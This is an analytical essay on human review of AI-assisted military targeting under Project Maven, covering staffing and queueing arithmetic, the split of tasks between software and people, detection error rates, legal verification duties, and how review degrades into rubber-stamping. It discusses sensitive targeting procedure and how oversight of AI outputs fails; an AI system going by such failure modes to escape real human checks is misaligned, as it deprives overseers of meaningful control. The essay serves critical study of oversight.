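At five minutes per check, one person can check 12 targets an hour, so 1,000 targets an hour would need at least 84 people (1,000 ÷ 12, rounded up). The table applies the same formula to the other rates, assuming that targets arrive evenly and that nobody does any other work.

| Rate | Time between targets | Time per target for a staff of 20 | People on duty for a five-minute check | People on duty for a one-hour check |
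|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 an hour (the army's aim) | 3.6 seconds | 72 seconds | 84 | 1,000 |
| 5,000 a day (the highest claimed capacity) | 17 seconds | 5.8 minutes | 18 | 209 |
| 1,000 a day (the first day in Iran) | 86 seconds | 29 minutes | 4 | 42 |
| 500 a day (the top of the later range) | 2.9 minutes | 58 minutes | 2 | 21 |

The army's aim of a thousand decisions an hour would give reviewers 24 times the hourly workload of the busiest day in Iran, and 48 to 80 times that of the later weeks. Spending an hour checking each of the first day's targets would have required 42 people on duty at all times, or a total staff of 84 in two twelve-hour shifts. That is a large team, but a headquarters running a war could find one. Spending an hour on each target at the army's rate would require a thousand people working at once, and Maven is supposed to make that kind of staff unnecessary.

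The figure of 72 seconds is also generous, because it applies only if each of the 20 people decides alone. If an imagery analyst, a weaponeer, a lawyer and an approving officer must each review every target, they would have an average of 18 seconds each, slightly less than the 20 seconds reported for some checks in Gaza. The specialists also cannot do one another's jobs, so if two of the 20 are lawyers and every target needs a legal check, each lawyer would have 7.2 seconds per target. A single commander who approved every target would have 3.6 seconds for each.

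However, the officer's rate of 80 an hour makes the aim look less far-fetched. At that rate, or 45 seconds per decision, 13 people could make a thousand decisions in an hour, compared with 34 people at the rate of 30 an hour without Maven. On this evidence, a cell of 20 might already be able to reach the number. The rate doesn't show whether 45 seconds is long enough to notice that a target is wrong. Kraus repeats a passage from Manson's book in which one officer describes agreeing with the algorithm as "Accept. Accept. Accept."

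Spreading the work over more units would allow much more time for each target. Ten cells of 20 people could make a thousand decisions an hour between them and spend 12 minutes of one person's time on each. A high rate of dismissals could also free up time, if the dismissals are easy. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 proposals are obvious mistakes, such as a tractor that software has labelled as a tank, and a person can discard each in ten seconds. The 20 people in a single cell have 72,000 seconds of working time in the hour and would spend 9,000 of them on the mistakes, leaving ten and a half minutes for each of the other 100 targets. If only half the proposals were easy to discard, the other 500 would get a little over two minutes each.

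This is the most favourable reading of the aim, and it may be close to what army leaders have in mind. It makes the share of dismissals essential to judging a cell's work. A cell making a thousand decisions an hour could be working carefully if it dismissed 90 per cent of what it saw, but could hardly be examining anything if it accepted 90 per cent.

### When targets arrive faster than staff can check them

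Suppose 20 people each take five minutes to check a target, so that together they can check 240 an hour. If software and analysts send them 1,000 an hour, the queue grows by 760 every hour, and after eight hours more than 6,000 targets are waiting. A target that arrives then will wait about 25 hours. A bunker will still be there after that delay, but a mobile launcher will probably have moved, and the picture somebody approves will be a day old.

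Queues also form when the staff is, on paper, large enough. Targets come in bunches, after a satellite pass for instance, and some take much longer to check than others. The simplest model in queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, has one reviewer, random arrivals and checks of widely varying length. The average wait is then

**wait = average length of a check × u ÷ (1 − u)**

where *u* is the share of the time that the reviewer is busy. With five-minute checks, a reviewer who is busy half the time keeps a target waiting five minutes on average. At 90 per cent the wait is 45 minutes, and at 95 per cent it is 95 minutes. Several reviewers who share one queue do better than this, but their waits also climb steeply as the slack runs out. The head counts in the table are therefore minimums. A commander who wants quick answers and full-length checks has to pay for people who sometimes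 have nothing to do, and they are an obvious place to look for savings.

If the queue keeps growing, commanders can bring in more reviewers, though trained ones are hard to find at short notice. They can delay or drop less urgent targets. They can also send reviewers fewer proposals, for example by having the software show only high-confidence detections. This protects the time for each check, but it hides some real targets and doesn't remove mistakes that the software makes with high confidence. Commanders can also approve targets in groups, such as all the buildings in one compound, which works well unless one building differs from the rest.

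The remaining possibility is to spend less time on each target. This is the easiest adjustment because nobody has to order it. A reviewer with a long queue and an impatient commander spends a little less time on each picture and may rely more on the machine's suggestion. The other adjustments leave a trace, such as a bigger staff or a longer list of expired targets. Hurried reviews still produce one approval per target, so unless somebody has logged the time spent on each, the files look the same as after careful reviews. Manson argues, in GZERO Media's summary, that the process before a commander's final call now moves so fast that the ability to cross-check is quietly eroding. Her evidence is mainly interviews, and the loss would be hard to measure without time logs.

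### Checking that happens before the war

These calculations all assume that the whole check happens when the target comes up. That was not true for much of the first day in Iran. Caine said the attack followed "months, and in some cases, years" of planning against its targets, and that the opening salvos hit hundreds of preplanned targets. CSIS also says US forces were working from Central Command's long-standing target list.

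Checking targets in advance greatly reduces the staff needed on the day of an attack. If a headquarters spends one hour checking each of 1,000 targets over six months, the work takes about five and a half hours a day, which is less than one full-time job. Four people on duty could then recheck every target for five minutes during a 24-hour attack on all 1,000, so staff would have spent more than an hour on each target.

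The early work is only useful if it is still correct when the weapons arrive. A five-minute recheck can confirm that a runway is still in place, but it may not reveal that a building changed hands years ago, particularly if the reviewer relies on the same old file that put the building on the list. Breaking Defense reports that the first-day strike on a school beside a Revolutionary Guard base was reportedly due to out-of-date intelligence. More time per decision that morning would have helped only if the reviewer had used it to check more recent information.

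The army's aim would leave targeteers much less chance to work ahead, because it concerns decisions on the battlefield, where many targets would be dynamic ones that a sensor had found minutes earlier. Nearly all the checking would have to be done within the hour, so these targets may get no attention beyond the 72 seconds.

Targets that staff had to develop during the campaign fall in between. As the original list ran out in Iran, more of the 300 to 500 targets a day must have been new. If 400 a day were new and each needed one hour of checking, the work would occupy 17 people around the clock, compared with four for the first day's rechecks. If each needed eight hours of research and checking, it would occupy 134. The slower weeks may therefore have strained Central Command's reviewers more than the opening day did, even though forces struck at least twice as many targets that day.

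## Which tasks software has taken over and which people still do

Whether 72 seconds, or even an hour, is enough to check a target depends on how much of the work a person still has to do. Lyddane (2024), in *138th Field Artillery Brigade Incorporates Artificial Intelligence*, describes how one small unit divided the work between people and software. In early 2024 the 138th Field Artillery Brigade, from the Kentucky National Guard, had five people using Maven at the American air operations centre in Qatar. Users set filters for what they wanted to find, and the software searched the incoming data and gave the results to an intelligence analyst. Operations staff then checked the results against the commander's objective. Confirmed targets could go digitally to the brigade's fire control staff in Jordan.

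Lyddane, a warrant officer in the brigade, writes that Maven speeds up the analyst's job but does not replace it. The account is publicity from a unit that likes the tool, but it broadly matches other descriptions of the system.

### The division of labour, task by task

Probasco lists seven tasks that soldiers practise in the 18th Airborne Corps's exercises, from finding a target to firing at it. The table adds approval and damage assessment.

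| Task | What software does | What people do | How well documented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | Searches satellite and drone images and marks possible targets | Choose where to search and what for, then look at the marked images | Well, in demonstrations and accounts by units |
| Identifying | Suggests what the object is | Confirm, correct or dismiss the label | The step well, its accuracy poorly |
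| Locating | Puts the object on a map with coordinates | Measure the exact aimpoint, as US procedure requires | Thinly |
| Filtering for lawful targets | Marks no-strike sites and friendly forces on the map | Decide whether an attack would be lawful and fit the commander's guidance | The display well, the legal review hardly at all |
| Prioritising | Helps to build a ranked list | Set the priorities and settle the order | Partly |
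| Assigning weapons | Ranks available aircraft and weapons by time, distance and fuel | Choose among them and work out what the weapon will do | The ranking well |
| Approving | Sends the request to the officers who must decide | Accept or reject the target | The procedure well, the time and care spent hardly at all |
| Firing | After approval, sends the order to the artillery's control system | Operate the weapon | Well for army artillery |
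| Assessing damage | Shows new images and stores the assessments | Judge what the strike did | Partly |

"Assigning weapons" covers two jobs, which Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco separate in their study of air planning. The first is weaponeering and the detailed planning of each mission. They think software is unlikely to do this reliably and that the work still needs experienced people, though software can collect the information those people use. The second is matching the available aircraft, crews and tankers to all the missions. They compare this with daily scheduling at FedEx or Amazon and expect that software could draft a plan in minutes. Review and revision might then take a few hours, compared with 12 to 18 hours for the whole job now.

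A complicated task can be easier to hand over to software than a simple one if its results are easier to check. A day's flying schedule is very complicated, but a computer can check whether two missions need the same tanker at the same time. There may be no way to verify before a strike whether a particular house is a command post, even though the question is simple to state.

### The claim that Maven performs four of six steps

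The widely repeated claim that Maven can perform four of the six steps in an attack does not appear in Probasco's 2024 study, which is cited as its source. The six steps are identifying a target, locating it, filtering for lawful targets, prioritising, assigning weapons and firing. The study lists seven tasks because it starts with finding.

The statement also doesn't fit the study's description of the software. Even if identifying and locating both count as automated, Maven would have to perform two of the other four steps to reach a total of four. Probasco describes software that helps soldiers choose targets and then sends their request up the chain of command for approval.

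The number may instead come from Manson's reporting. She told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that Maven's developers had counted six points in their decision process where a person was involved. Computers were replacing people at three of these points, and at a fourth the person was becoming a supervisor. That makes four points changed by the software, although a person is still present at one of them. Manson was describing the system as she found it in 2023 and 2024, and she did not name the six points in the interview, so it is unclear which rows of the table they correspond to.

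Manson also noted that American military leaders often promise there will always be a human in the loop, but their policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". She reads that phrase as something closer to supervision. On that reading, software could take over more of the six points without any change in policy, as long as a suitable person still supervised it.

### Why people still confirm detections

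OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes the corps's first test of Maven, in which a missile unit hit a practice tank. The system sent its message to the launcher only after soldiers had confirmed the software's choice.

The software's accuracy at the time was one good reason for that step. UAS Vision reported that during trials in the Middle East in December 2017, the first algorithms correctly labelled people, cars and buildings in drone video about 60 per cent of the time. Just over a week and several software updates later, the figure was around 80 per cent. In the best-known comparison with people, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time in tests, while analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps managed 84 per cent, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a newsletter summary of Bloomberg's 2024 reporting.

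The models' performance also depended heavily on where they were used. According to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's 2026 book, models with a 70 per cent success rate in Afghanistan fell to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. Snow in Ukraine and Russian tanks that had lost their turrets also caused trouble. Manson told Hendrix that spray on a drone boat's lens could make an algorithm lose track of a ship.

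All these figures are old. The 60 per cent probably understates what the software can do in late 2026, because image recognition has improved greatly and Maven's developers have had years of new data to train it on. There seems to be no newer public figure for the software or for soldiers.

Taken at face value, the 2024 comparison made confirmation well worth the time. A unit that accepted every label would have had about 40 wrong out of 100, against 16 if its soldiers had labelled everything themselves. (This assumes that soldiers do equally well with the machine's answer already in front of them. They may not, because people tend to go along with a machine's suggestion.)

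When targets are rare, even a much better detector would need somebody to check its results. Suppose an area contains 10 missile launchers and 10,000 ordinary trucks, and the software finds nine of the launchers but also mistakes 1 per cent of the trucks for launchers. It has classified 99 per cent of the vehicles correctly, but about 92 per cent of the vehicles it flags as launchers are trucks, because it has flagged 100 trucks and only nine launchers. An analyst who checks only the flagged vehicles can reject the trucks but will miss the tenth launcher.

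Checking only the detections that the software marks as doubtful is risky, even though it would save time. According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, image classifiers can report a wrong answer with high confidence, and there are generally no tools yet that warn an operator when an output is more likely to be wrong. Even when the software correctly labels an object as a truck, somebody still has to find out whether it is carrying rockets or flour.

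People also miss things when they search video. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson describes five people who watched drone video all day and still missed a lot. In Somalia, where the military tried some of the first algorithms, one algorithm spotted a person hiding in bushes whom no analyst had seen, which won over some people who had doubted the project. It therefore makes sense for software to search and for people to reject its mistakes, provided they have time to look.

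### Tasks that are new or have grown

Software has also created work, some of it in preparing data. *Point, click, destroy* reports that a single algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labelled images. At half a minute per image, that is about 83 hours of labelling. In November 2025 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency awarded a contract worth up to $708 million over seven years for labelling images for Maven's models. Few of these labellers would be counted in a targeting cell's staff, although the cell's detections depend on their work.

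People also have to keep the data current during a war. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Maven's algorithms were not ready for snow or for the tanks they had to find. Manson told Bateman that the American staff in Europe collected more satellite images, had algorithms retrained overnight and called Microsoft and Amazon to demand better ones. In 2021 and 2022, people also had to narrow more than 1,500 candidate algorithms to about two dozen for use in Ukraine.

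Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco conclude that access to data is a bigger obstacle to further automation than writing the software. Much of the information that air and ammunition planners need is in spreadsheets and slides that only one unit holds. They recommend that the Pentagon pay for teams at the major headquarters to help with data and evaluation. These teams would require extra posts, even as software makes others unnecessary.

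Another new task is judging when an algorithm has become less accurate, as soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps did when the weather changed. A soldier has to look at the picture itself to see what the software has missed or marked by mistake. This would be much harder for a soldier who looked only at the boxes the software draws.

Filters need similar care. The analyst would have to go through many irrelevant detections if the 138th Brigade's staff set theirs too wide, and would never see some real targets if they set them too narrow, an error no later check would reveal. Manson tells Bateman more broadly that deciding what to ask of AI has become the difficult work, and that people have to do it. Finding targets faster does little to help a headquarters that has misjudged the enemy's will to fight.

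People must also design the screens and the approval steps. In Somalia, the first detections flickered on and off because the software analyzed each video frame separately, and the analysts soon stopped using it. The project then sent someone who knew drone analysts' work to sit with them and adjust the software. They had to decide, among other things, whether to mark a person with an outline or a solid blob. A blob could cover a weapon on the person's shoulder, which the analyst needed to see.

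The order of approvals is also a design choice. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe decision-support systems that let users run steps one after another or at the same time. Running them at the same time is faster, but a lawyer may then be assessing an attack on a missile truck while the imagery analyst is changing the label to a crane. Whoever sets up the workflow has to make sure the change reaches the lawyer before the approval goes out.

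Faster targeting also creates more work outside the cell. Artillery that fires faster runs out of ammunition sooner, and staff still coordinate resupply largely by voice, email and chat. The stock reports they rely on are reputed to be incomplete and inaccurate. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco want software to take on much of the resupply planning as well.

### Where the freed time goes

The case for this automation is that it gives people more time to think. Its best-known version is Cukor's estimate that 97 per cent of the time goes to gathering data and 3 per cent to analysis. On that estimate, even modest help with gathering would leave much more time for analysis. DVIDS's *The Brain of the Battlefield*, an army article about V Corps, makes the same case more generally, describing AI as a way to add to soldiers' expertise, not to replace soldiers or leaders.

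By Cukor's numbers, the benefit could be large, but it could also easily disappear. If a target takes 100 minutes of one person's time, with 97 spent gathering information and 3 analyzing it, ten people working ten-hour shifts can handle a total of 60 targets a day. If software halves the gathering time, their commander can use the time saved in different ways.

| Use of the saved time | People | Targets a day | Analysis per target |
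|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 10 | 60 | 3 minutes |
| More analysis | 10 | 60 | 51.5 minutes |
| More targets | 10 | 116 | 3 minutes |
| Fewer people | Just over 5 | 60 | 3 minutes |

With the same software, the commander could have people give each target 17 times as much thought, or none. The commander could also choose something in between, and putting even a small share of the time saved into analysis would be a big improvement. Ten extra minutes on each target, for example, would more than quadruple the analysis and still let the same ten people handle 97 targets a day.

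The available evidence suggests that Maven was developed to make targeting faster. Probasco reports that General Michael Kurilla, who championed the project at the 18th Airborne Corps, assessed its progress by the efficiency of targeting. In March 2026 Admiral Cooper of Central Command wrote that people would always make the final decisions about what to shoot, and that AI could reduce processes that took hours or even days to seconds. The corps's best-known figures are for its small staff and high number of decisions, and no prominent figure for Maven is for an increase in the time people spend on each target.

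Even supporters of automation tend to count the hours it saves twice. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write in one sentence that automated scheduling would let air planners concentrate on oversight and review and would reduce the number of planners. Both can happen if the savings are large enough, but someone has to decide how many of the hours go to review before the posts are cut. They make this choice explicit in their ammunition example, where staff could use the time either to respond faster or to study the plan and consider alternatives for longer than they can now.

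Leaders may underestimate the people and time that judgement still takes, because AI does not speed up every step equally. Officers have learned over generations, sometimes painfully, to double-check the information they receive. Software should make this easier by putting the sources side by side, but staff may check less if they assume the system has already compared everything.

The objection is that the software's benefits for judgement depend on how a headquarters staffs the work. It does not show that the older process was better. By Cukor's estimate, that process left hardly any time for analysis, and the copying it required caused errors. A headquarters could answer the objection by publishing the average time its reviewers spent on each target before and after it adopted Maven.

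### How targeteers will learn to judge

Much of the work that software takes over is junior work, such as searching images, assembling files and checking sources against each other. People also learn the job by doing this work. Fewer than half of the staff at the 2003 air operations centre had formal training for their jobs, so many of the others must have learned as they worked. If new analysts start by confirming the boxes that software draws on images, it is not clear how they will learn to tell when a box is wrong.

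The people who made Maven useful had learned their trade without it. Before running the corps's programme, O'Callaghan was a field artilleryman and coordinated fire support for a battalion and for a larger joint task force. Cukor had been a Marine intelligence officer. Probasco calls such leaders trilingual because they understand operations, technology and military contracting. Probasco recommends career paths and promotion rules that would produce more of them, but these wouldn't settle what a young imagery analyst should practise.

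The army's recent statements are mainly about getting the software into use. In March 2026 the army announced that its Combined Arms Command would bring Maven into its training. An officer quoted in the V Corps article says the aim is to build systems that fit the way the unit fights, not to make every soldier an AI expert. This is reasonable for most users, who shouldn't need to know how a neural network works, but a targeteer needs to know when the tool fails.

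Manson gave Hendrix an example from Afghanistan in 2001, long before Maven. American troops were using a device to call in a strike when its battery ran out. When the device came back on, its coordinates had reset to its own position, and the strike hit the Americans. A user who knew about the reset could have caught the mistake in seconds. She concluded that operators must train for the worst cases, which the military too often discovers in the field.

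Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco recommend training and certifying operators, and retraining people as well as algorithms. They also want command centres to use the new tools during real operations, partly to build up experienced users. Experience with the software is valuable, but it differs from experience with targets. *Innovation and Autonomy in Future War* (2026), from West Point's Modern War Journal, has articles on training officers for modern war and on the role of humans in AI-supported fires.

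Cukor's own estimate is a good reply to the worry about junior work. If analysts really spent 3 per cent of their time on analysis, they got 18 minutes of practice in judgement in a ten-hour shift. The rest was mostly training in how to get data out of awkward systems. Software could give beginners far more cases in a day than the old process did, but they would learn judgement only if they formed a view before seeing the machine's label and someone told them afterwards whether they had been right.

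A shortage of experienced people would take years to appear. In an invented example, a headquarters has ten senior reviewers who each stay for five years, so it needs two new ones a year. If juniors serve for four years and one in four becomes a senior reviewer, it has to take in eight juniors a year. Any force that promotes from within has some ratio like this. If software then allows the headquarters to take in only two juniors a year, the supply of new senior reviewers stays the same for the first four years, because the earlier juniors are still coming through. After that, it falls to one every two years, which in the long run fills only two or three of the ten senior posts.

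By then the headquarters might also find it hard to work without the software. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that having too few people in the process would leave a force less resilient if the system failed. A force can also lose parts of the software for reasons unrelated to the enemy. CSIS reports that the language model in Maven came from a single company, Anthropic, and that after a contract dispute in 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its models within six months. The language model is only one component, and replacing it with another company's model takes less time than replacing an experienced reviewer.

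## What separates a real review from a nominal one

Experienced reviewers are worth keeping only if their checks change which targets a commander approves. That depends on how often they reject wrong targets compared with right ones.

Let *e* be the share of proposed targets that are wrong, for example because a supposed barracks is a clinic. Let *d* be the chance that review rejects a wrong target, and *f* the chance that it rejects a right one. Among N proposals, N × e are wrong, and review misses a share 1 − d of them:

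**wrong targets approved = N × e × (1 − d)**

Suppose analysts and software propose 1,000 targets, of which 50 (5 per cent) are wrong. If d, the share of wrong targets that reviewers reject, is 90 per cent, they approve 5 wrong targets; if d is 10 per cent, they approve 45.

A review is real if reviewers reject a larger share of the wrong targets (d) than of the right ones (f), and wholly nominal if the two shares are equal. If both are 10 per cent, reviewers reject 5 of the 50 wrong targets and 95 of the 950 right ones. Of the 900 targets they approve, 45 are wrong, which is still 5 per cent, the same share they could expect from rejecting 100 targets at random. Few reviews are that ineffective, so in practice what matters is the size of the gap between d and f.

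A high d is not enough, because a reviewer who rejects 60 per cent of everything catches 30 of the 50 wrong targets but also throws out 570 good ones. In psychology, signal detection theory separates sensitivity (how well people tell errors from correct answers) from response bias (how readily they report an error). *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who supervise AI. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which uses language models as the overseers, adds that a judge's accuracy can change because it gets better at telling errors from correct answers or because it reports errors more readily, and that a single accuracy score doesn't show which. A commander who tells staff to be more careful after a bad strike may simply raise d and f together.

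The value of d also depends on the kind of mistake. Suppose 40 of the 50 wrong targets are mislabelled vehicles and 10 are buildings with outdated records. Reviewers who catch 38 of the vehicles and none of the buildings have an overall d of 76 per cent, but their d for buildings is zero, so their review of buildings is nominal.

### What a low rejection rate can hide

Reviewers who reject very few targets may be approving them without properly checking, or they may be checking the output of very good software. The share they reject is e × d + (1 − e) × f, where e is the share of proposed targets that are wrong, d is the share of wrong targets that reviewers reject, and f is the share of correct targets that they reject. Very different combinations of these values can produce the same rejection rate.

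| Per 1,000 proposals | Accurate software, real review | Poor software, nominal review |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong targets proposed | 10 | 200 |
| Chance of rejecting a wrong one (d) | 90% | 1.9% |
| Chance of rejecting a right one (f) | 1% | 1.9% |
| Targets rejected | 19 | 19 |
| Wrong targets approved | 1 | 196 |

An inspector with only the approval logs would see 98 per cent approved in both headquarters. To tell them apart, the inspector would need to know which targets were wrong, and that is hard to find out in war. Forces mostly don't strike the targets they reject, so they seldom learn whether the rejections were correct. It may also be hard to tell what a destroyed building was used for.

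The American air force had this problem in the late 1960s with Igloo White, a network of sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail. Computers used the sensor data to predict where supply convoys would be, and aircraft bombed those places. According to Artificial Bureaucracy, the sensors could not distinguish trucks from ox carts, and nobody outside the programme had the standing to challenge its results. The air force claimed 46,000 trucks destroyed or damaged. The CIA found that the claims for one year exceeded the number of trucks believed to be in all of North Vietnam.

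Civilian regulators face a milder version of this problem. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum) describes a choice between checklists, which are simple but may not show whether oversight works, and experiments, which are expensive.

### Five conditions for a real review

Even without a measurement of d, it is possible to ask whether reviewers are in a position to detect a mistake and act on it. They need:

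1. enough time for the question that the target raises
2. information that does not come from the proposal or its sources
3. the competence to interpret that information
4. the authority to refuse the target, or to hold it until somebody answers a question
5. confidence that refusing will not bring a penalty.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) derives a similar list for AI systems in general. It says an overseer must have causal power (an action that would make a difference), epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation), self-control and intentions that fit the role. It warns about "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. A targeting equivalent would be a comment box that nobody reads before the strike. The paper also argues that causal power, knowledge and self-control are together sufficient for moral responsibility.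 An officer who signs without the power or the knowledge to stop a mistake may therefore carry the formal blame for something he or she could not have prevented.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) separates monitoring from intervention, and people can be capable of one but not the other. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), gives examples from civilian government. Between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm in Poland sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers could override it, but they had too much work and too little training, and some managers discouraged or forbade overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff could reject automated debt notices, but many processed them without a proper review because their performance targets rewarded volume. The EDPS selected these cases as failures,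 so they show how a review can become nominal but not how often it does.

The American agencies that vet targets can advise the commander but cannot refuse a target. As for penalties, Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Hegseth removed senior military lawyers without publicly citing misconduct and replaced the top lawyers of the army, navy and air force. This doesn't show that anyone lost a post for refusing a target, but a junior lawyer might well think about the removals before objecting to one.

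A check can meet all five conditions and still be fast. Suppose software labels a vehicle in an open field as a tank. An imagery analyst opens a newer picture from another satellite, sees a tractor pulling a plough and dismisses the detection, all in ten seconds. Nobody complains, because rejecting wrong detections is part of the analyst's job. EDPS similarly notes that confirming that a picture shows a person driving takes less time than judging whether the driver has broken a rule.

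The check before the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade was slow but still nominal. The CIA had proposed a Yugoslav supply headquarters as a target. Its analysts had a street address but no coordinates, so they worked out a position from three outdated maps. The bombs hit the embassy, 440 metres from the intended building, and killed three Chinese journalists. The State Department knew the embassy had recently moved, but the military's database of facilities still had the old location.

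Several reviews failed to find the mistake. Jon Lindsay, a former navy intelligence officer whose account Artificial Bureaucracy draws on, attributes this to circular reporting. Each validation relied on the one before, so a single repeated error looked like several confirmations. The reviewers had far more than ten seconds and presumably knew their jobs, but they had no independent information about the address. On the night of the strike, an analyst telephoned headquarters with doubts. When asked about collateral damage, the analyst could not name a specific concern, and the attack went ahead.

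### Human in the loop and meaningful human control

"Human in the loop" describes a workflow in which nothing proceeds until a person acts. The term applies equally to a reviewer who catches 45 of the 50 wrong targets and one who catches 5. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates human-in-the-loop review as the strongest and slowest kind of oversight but warns that it "degrades into rubber-stamping under throughput". A person "on the loop", who watches the system and can step in, might catch more errors than a hurried person in the loop if a good alarm flags suspicious cases.

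"Meaningful human control" is a broader idea from the debate about autonomous weapons. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) traces it to the worry that such weapons could operate over a large area for long periods without a human supervisor, and defines it as a supervisory relationship in which a person directly oversees a system's actions and can intervene. Other definitions add that the system's behaviour must respond to human reasons and that an identifiable person must bear responsibility. Article 36, a British campaign group, left the meaning of "meaningful" to further policy discussion. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) partly answers that question by suggesting that control requires meaningful deliberation, which is slow, analytical thinking in which people question their assumptions.

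Real review is a narrower notion than the power to cancel any attack or personal responsibility for the result. A commander may have both and still approve 45 of the 50 wrong targets. A reviewer with an excellent record of catching errors may also have no way to recall a missile in flight. A House bill would extend Directive 3000.09, the American policy on autonomous weapons, to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

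### The legal duty to verify a target

The law of war includes a duty to check targets, though it does not mention real or nominal review. Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, those who plan or decide upon an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that its objectives are military and not civilian or specially protected. The duty therefore falls on the commander who approves a target and the staff who plan the attack, not on software. It is debatable whether it also falls on an analyst who only confirms a label, because that may not count as planning.

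How much checking the Protocol requires depends largely on the meaning of "feasible". When Algeria joined, it declared that feasibility must be judged by the circumstances, information and means available at the time. WIPO, a United Nations agency, has the text. On that reading, the duty concerns effort more than results. A commander who did everything feasible has met it even if the strike hit a clinic. Skipping an easy check arguably breaches it, even if the building turns out to be a barracks.

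The law sets no minimum value for d, or for how certain a commander must be. *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019) argues against treating the required certainty as a single threshold, partly because targeting does not work that way in practice. European data protection law is more explicit about review, though it concerns personal data rather than air strikes. According to IAPP's *WP29 releases guidelines on profiling under the GDPR*, a company cannot escape the limits on automated decisions by having employees rubber-stamp those decisions, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the outcome.

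The United States has not ratified the Protocol and states its own rule in the Pentagon's Law of War Manual. The 2015 edition rejected any legal presumption that a person or object is civilian, in a passage quoted in *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, a commentary from West Point's Lieber Institute. In July 2023 the Pentagon reversed this position and added a section on feasible precautions to verify targets, which Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* lists as section 5.5.3. At the same time, the Department of Defense said the law does not prevent commanders from acting "at the speed of relevance" on good-faith assessments of the information they have. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department’s Law of War*, considers the changes significant but says they create confusion about implementation.

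Speed matters legally because a staff's size and tools help determine what is feasible. If a headquarters has 20 people and 1,000 targets an hour, its commander could say that the staff had only 72 seconds of one person's time for each target. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, worry about such reasoning. They think fast, software-driven operations may become the norm against which lawyers judge what is "reasonable" or "feasible", which would loosen the standard without any change to the legal text. In their view, the duties to distinguish civilians, take precautions and weigh proportionality all depend on being able, in practice, to question the information before an attack. They also regard verification as continuous, which would make maintaining a target database part of the duty.

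Software can also make the duty stricter. According to another Lieber Institute commentary, the meaning of "feasible" has changed along with methods of gathering and combining information. If a reviewer can now compare a target with a recent satellite image in a few seconds, it is hard to argue that the comparison was not feasible.

### The argument that review becomes nominal

Critics of fast targeting rarely set out their argument in full. Put together from several of them, it has four premises and a conclusion.

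1. Faster targeting leaves reviewers less time for each target.
2. Smaller staffs and shared software mean that fewer people examine a target using information of their own.
3. Reviewers tend to defer to what the software shows them.
4. Commands reward the number of targets processed and seldom reward a refusal.
5. Therefore d falls towards f, although a person still approves every target.

Reducing review time does harm only if reviewers were using that time to check, and losing a reviewer does harm only if that person sometimes noticed things that others missed. Rewarding output works a little differently because it discourages refusals of every kind. It can lower both d and f, letting through more wrong targets as well as more right ones.

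Woodcock and Dorsey come closest to making the whole argument. They list speed, scale and "cognitive outsourcing" (uncritical reliance on the output of integrated software), and conclude that operators increasingly approve outputs instead of questioning the intelligence behind them. Jones and Kinsella (2026), in *Iran war shows how AI speeds up military ‘kill chains’*, also see a risk that people will play a more passive role, "reviewing and rubber-stamping the work of AI". They cite the sidelining of military lawyers as well as the pressure for speed. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public opinion in nine countries, notes in passing that time pressure may make military oversight "more formal than meaningful".

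*Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) illustrates deference to machines with the case of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. In Crootof's account, the ship's combat system showed the airliner with the icon of a fighter jet, and the crew fired despite data that contradicted the icon. Crootof writes that having a human in the loop "is not a solution". But she does not think nominal review is inevitable, because good design could prevent most of these problems if the Pentagon were committed to it.

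### Baker on judgement inside slow procedure

Kevin Baker, who wrote the Artificial Bureaucracy essay and a revised version for The Guardian, gives a more unusual explanation for the loss of independent checks. He argues that an organisation run on formal procedure still needs people to interpret the rules and notice when a case doesn't fit them. It can't easily admit this, because its authority depends on appearing to follow rules rather than anyone's discretion. People therefore exercise judgement during work that looks routine, such as meetings, reports to senior officers and queries about a file.

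Reformers who measure the process see these activities only as delay, so they remove them and keep the official steps, which appear in Maven as columns that a target moves across. Baker thinks this removes the occasion when somebody might have said that a target looked odd.

Baker's best evidence is Lieutenant Colonel John Fyfe's study of the 2003 air operations centre. British officers led some of the shifts that handled urgent targets, and they reconsidered risks before approving an attack, while their American counterparts pressed ahead. Fyfe called this "a very positive dampening effect". The British-led shifts had no friendly-fire incidents and no significant collateral damage. The comparison is useful because both nationalities worked in the same building on the same war. However, the British also had stricter rules of engagement, and Baker gives no matching count for the American shifts,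 so it is unclear how much slowness alone contributed. The British officers were also in charge, so they could exercise caution openly, which differs from using judgement hidden in clerical work.

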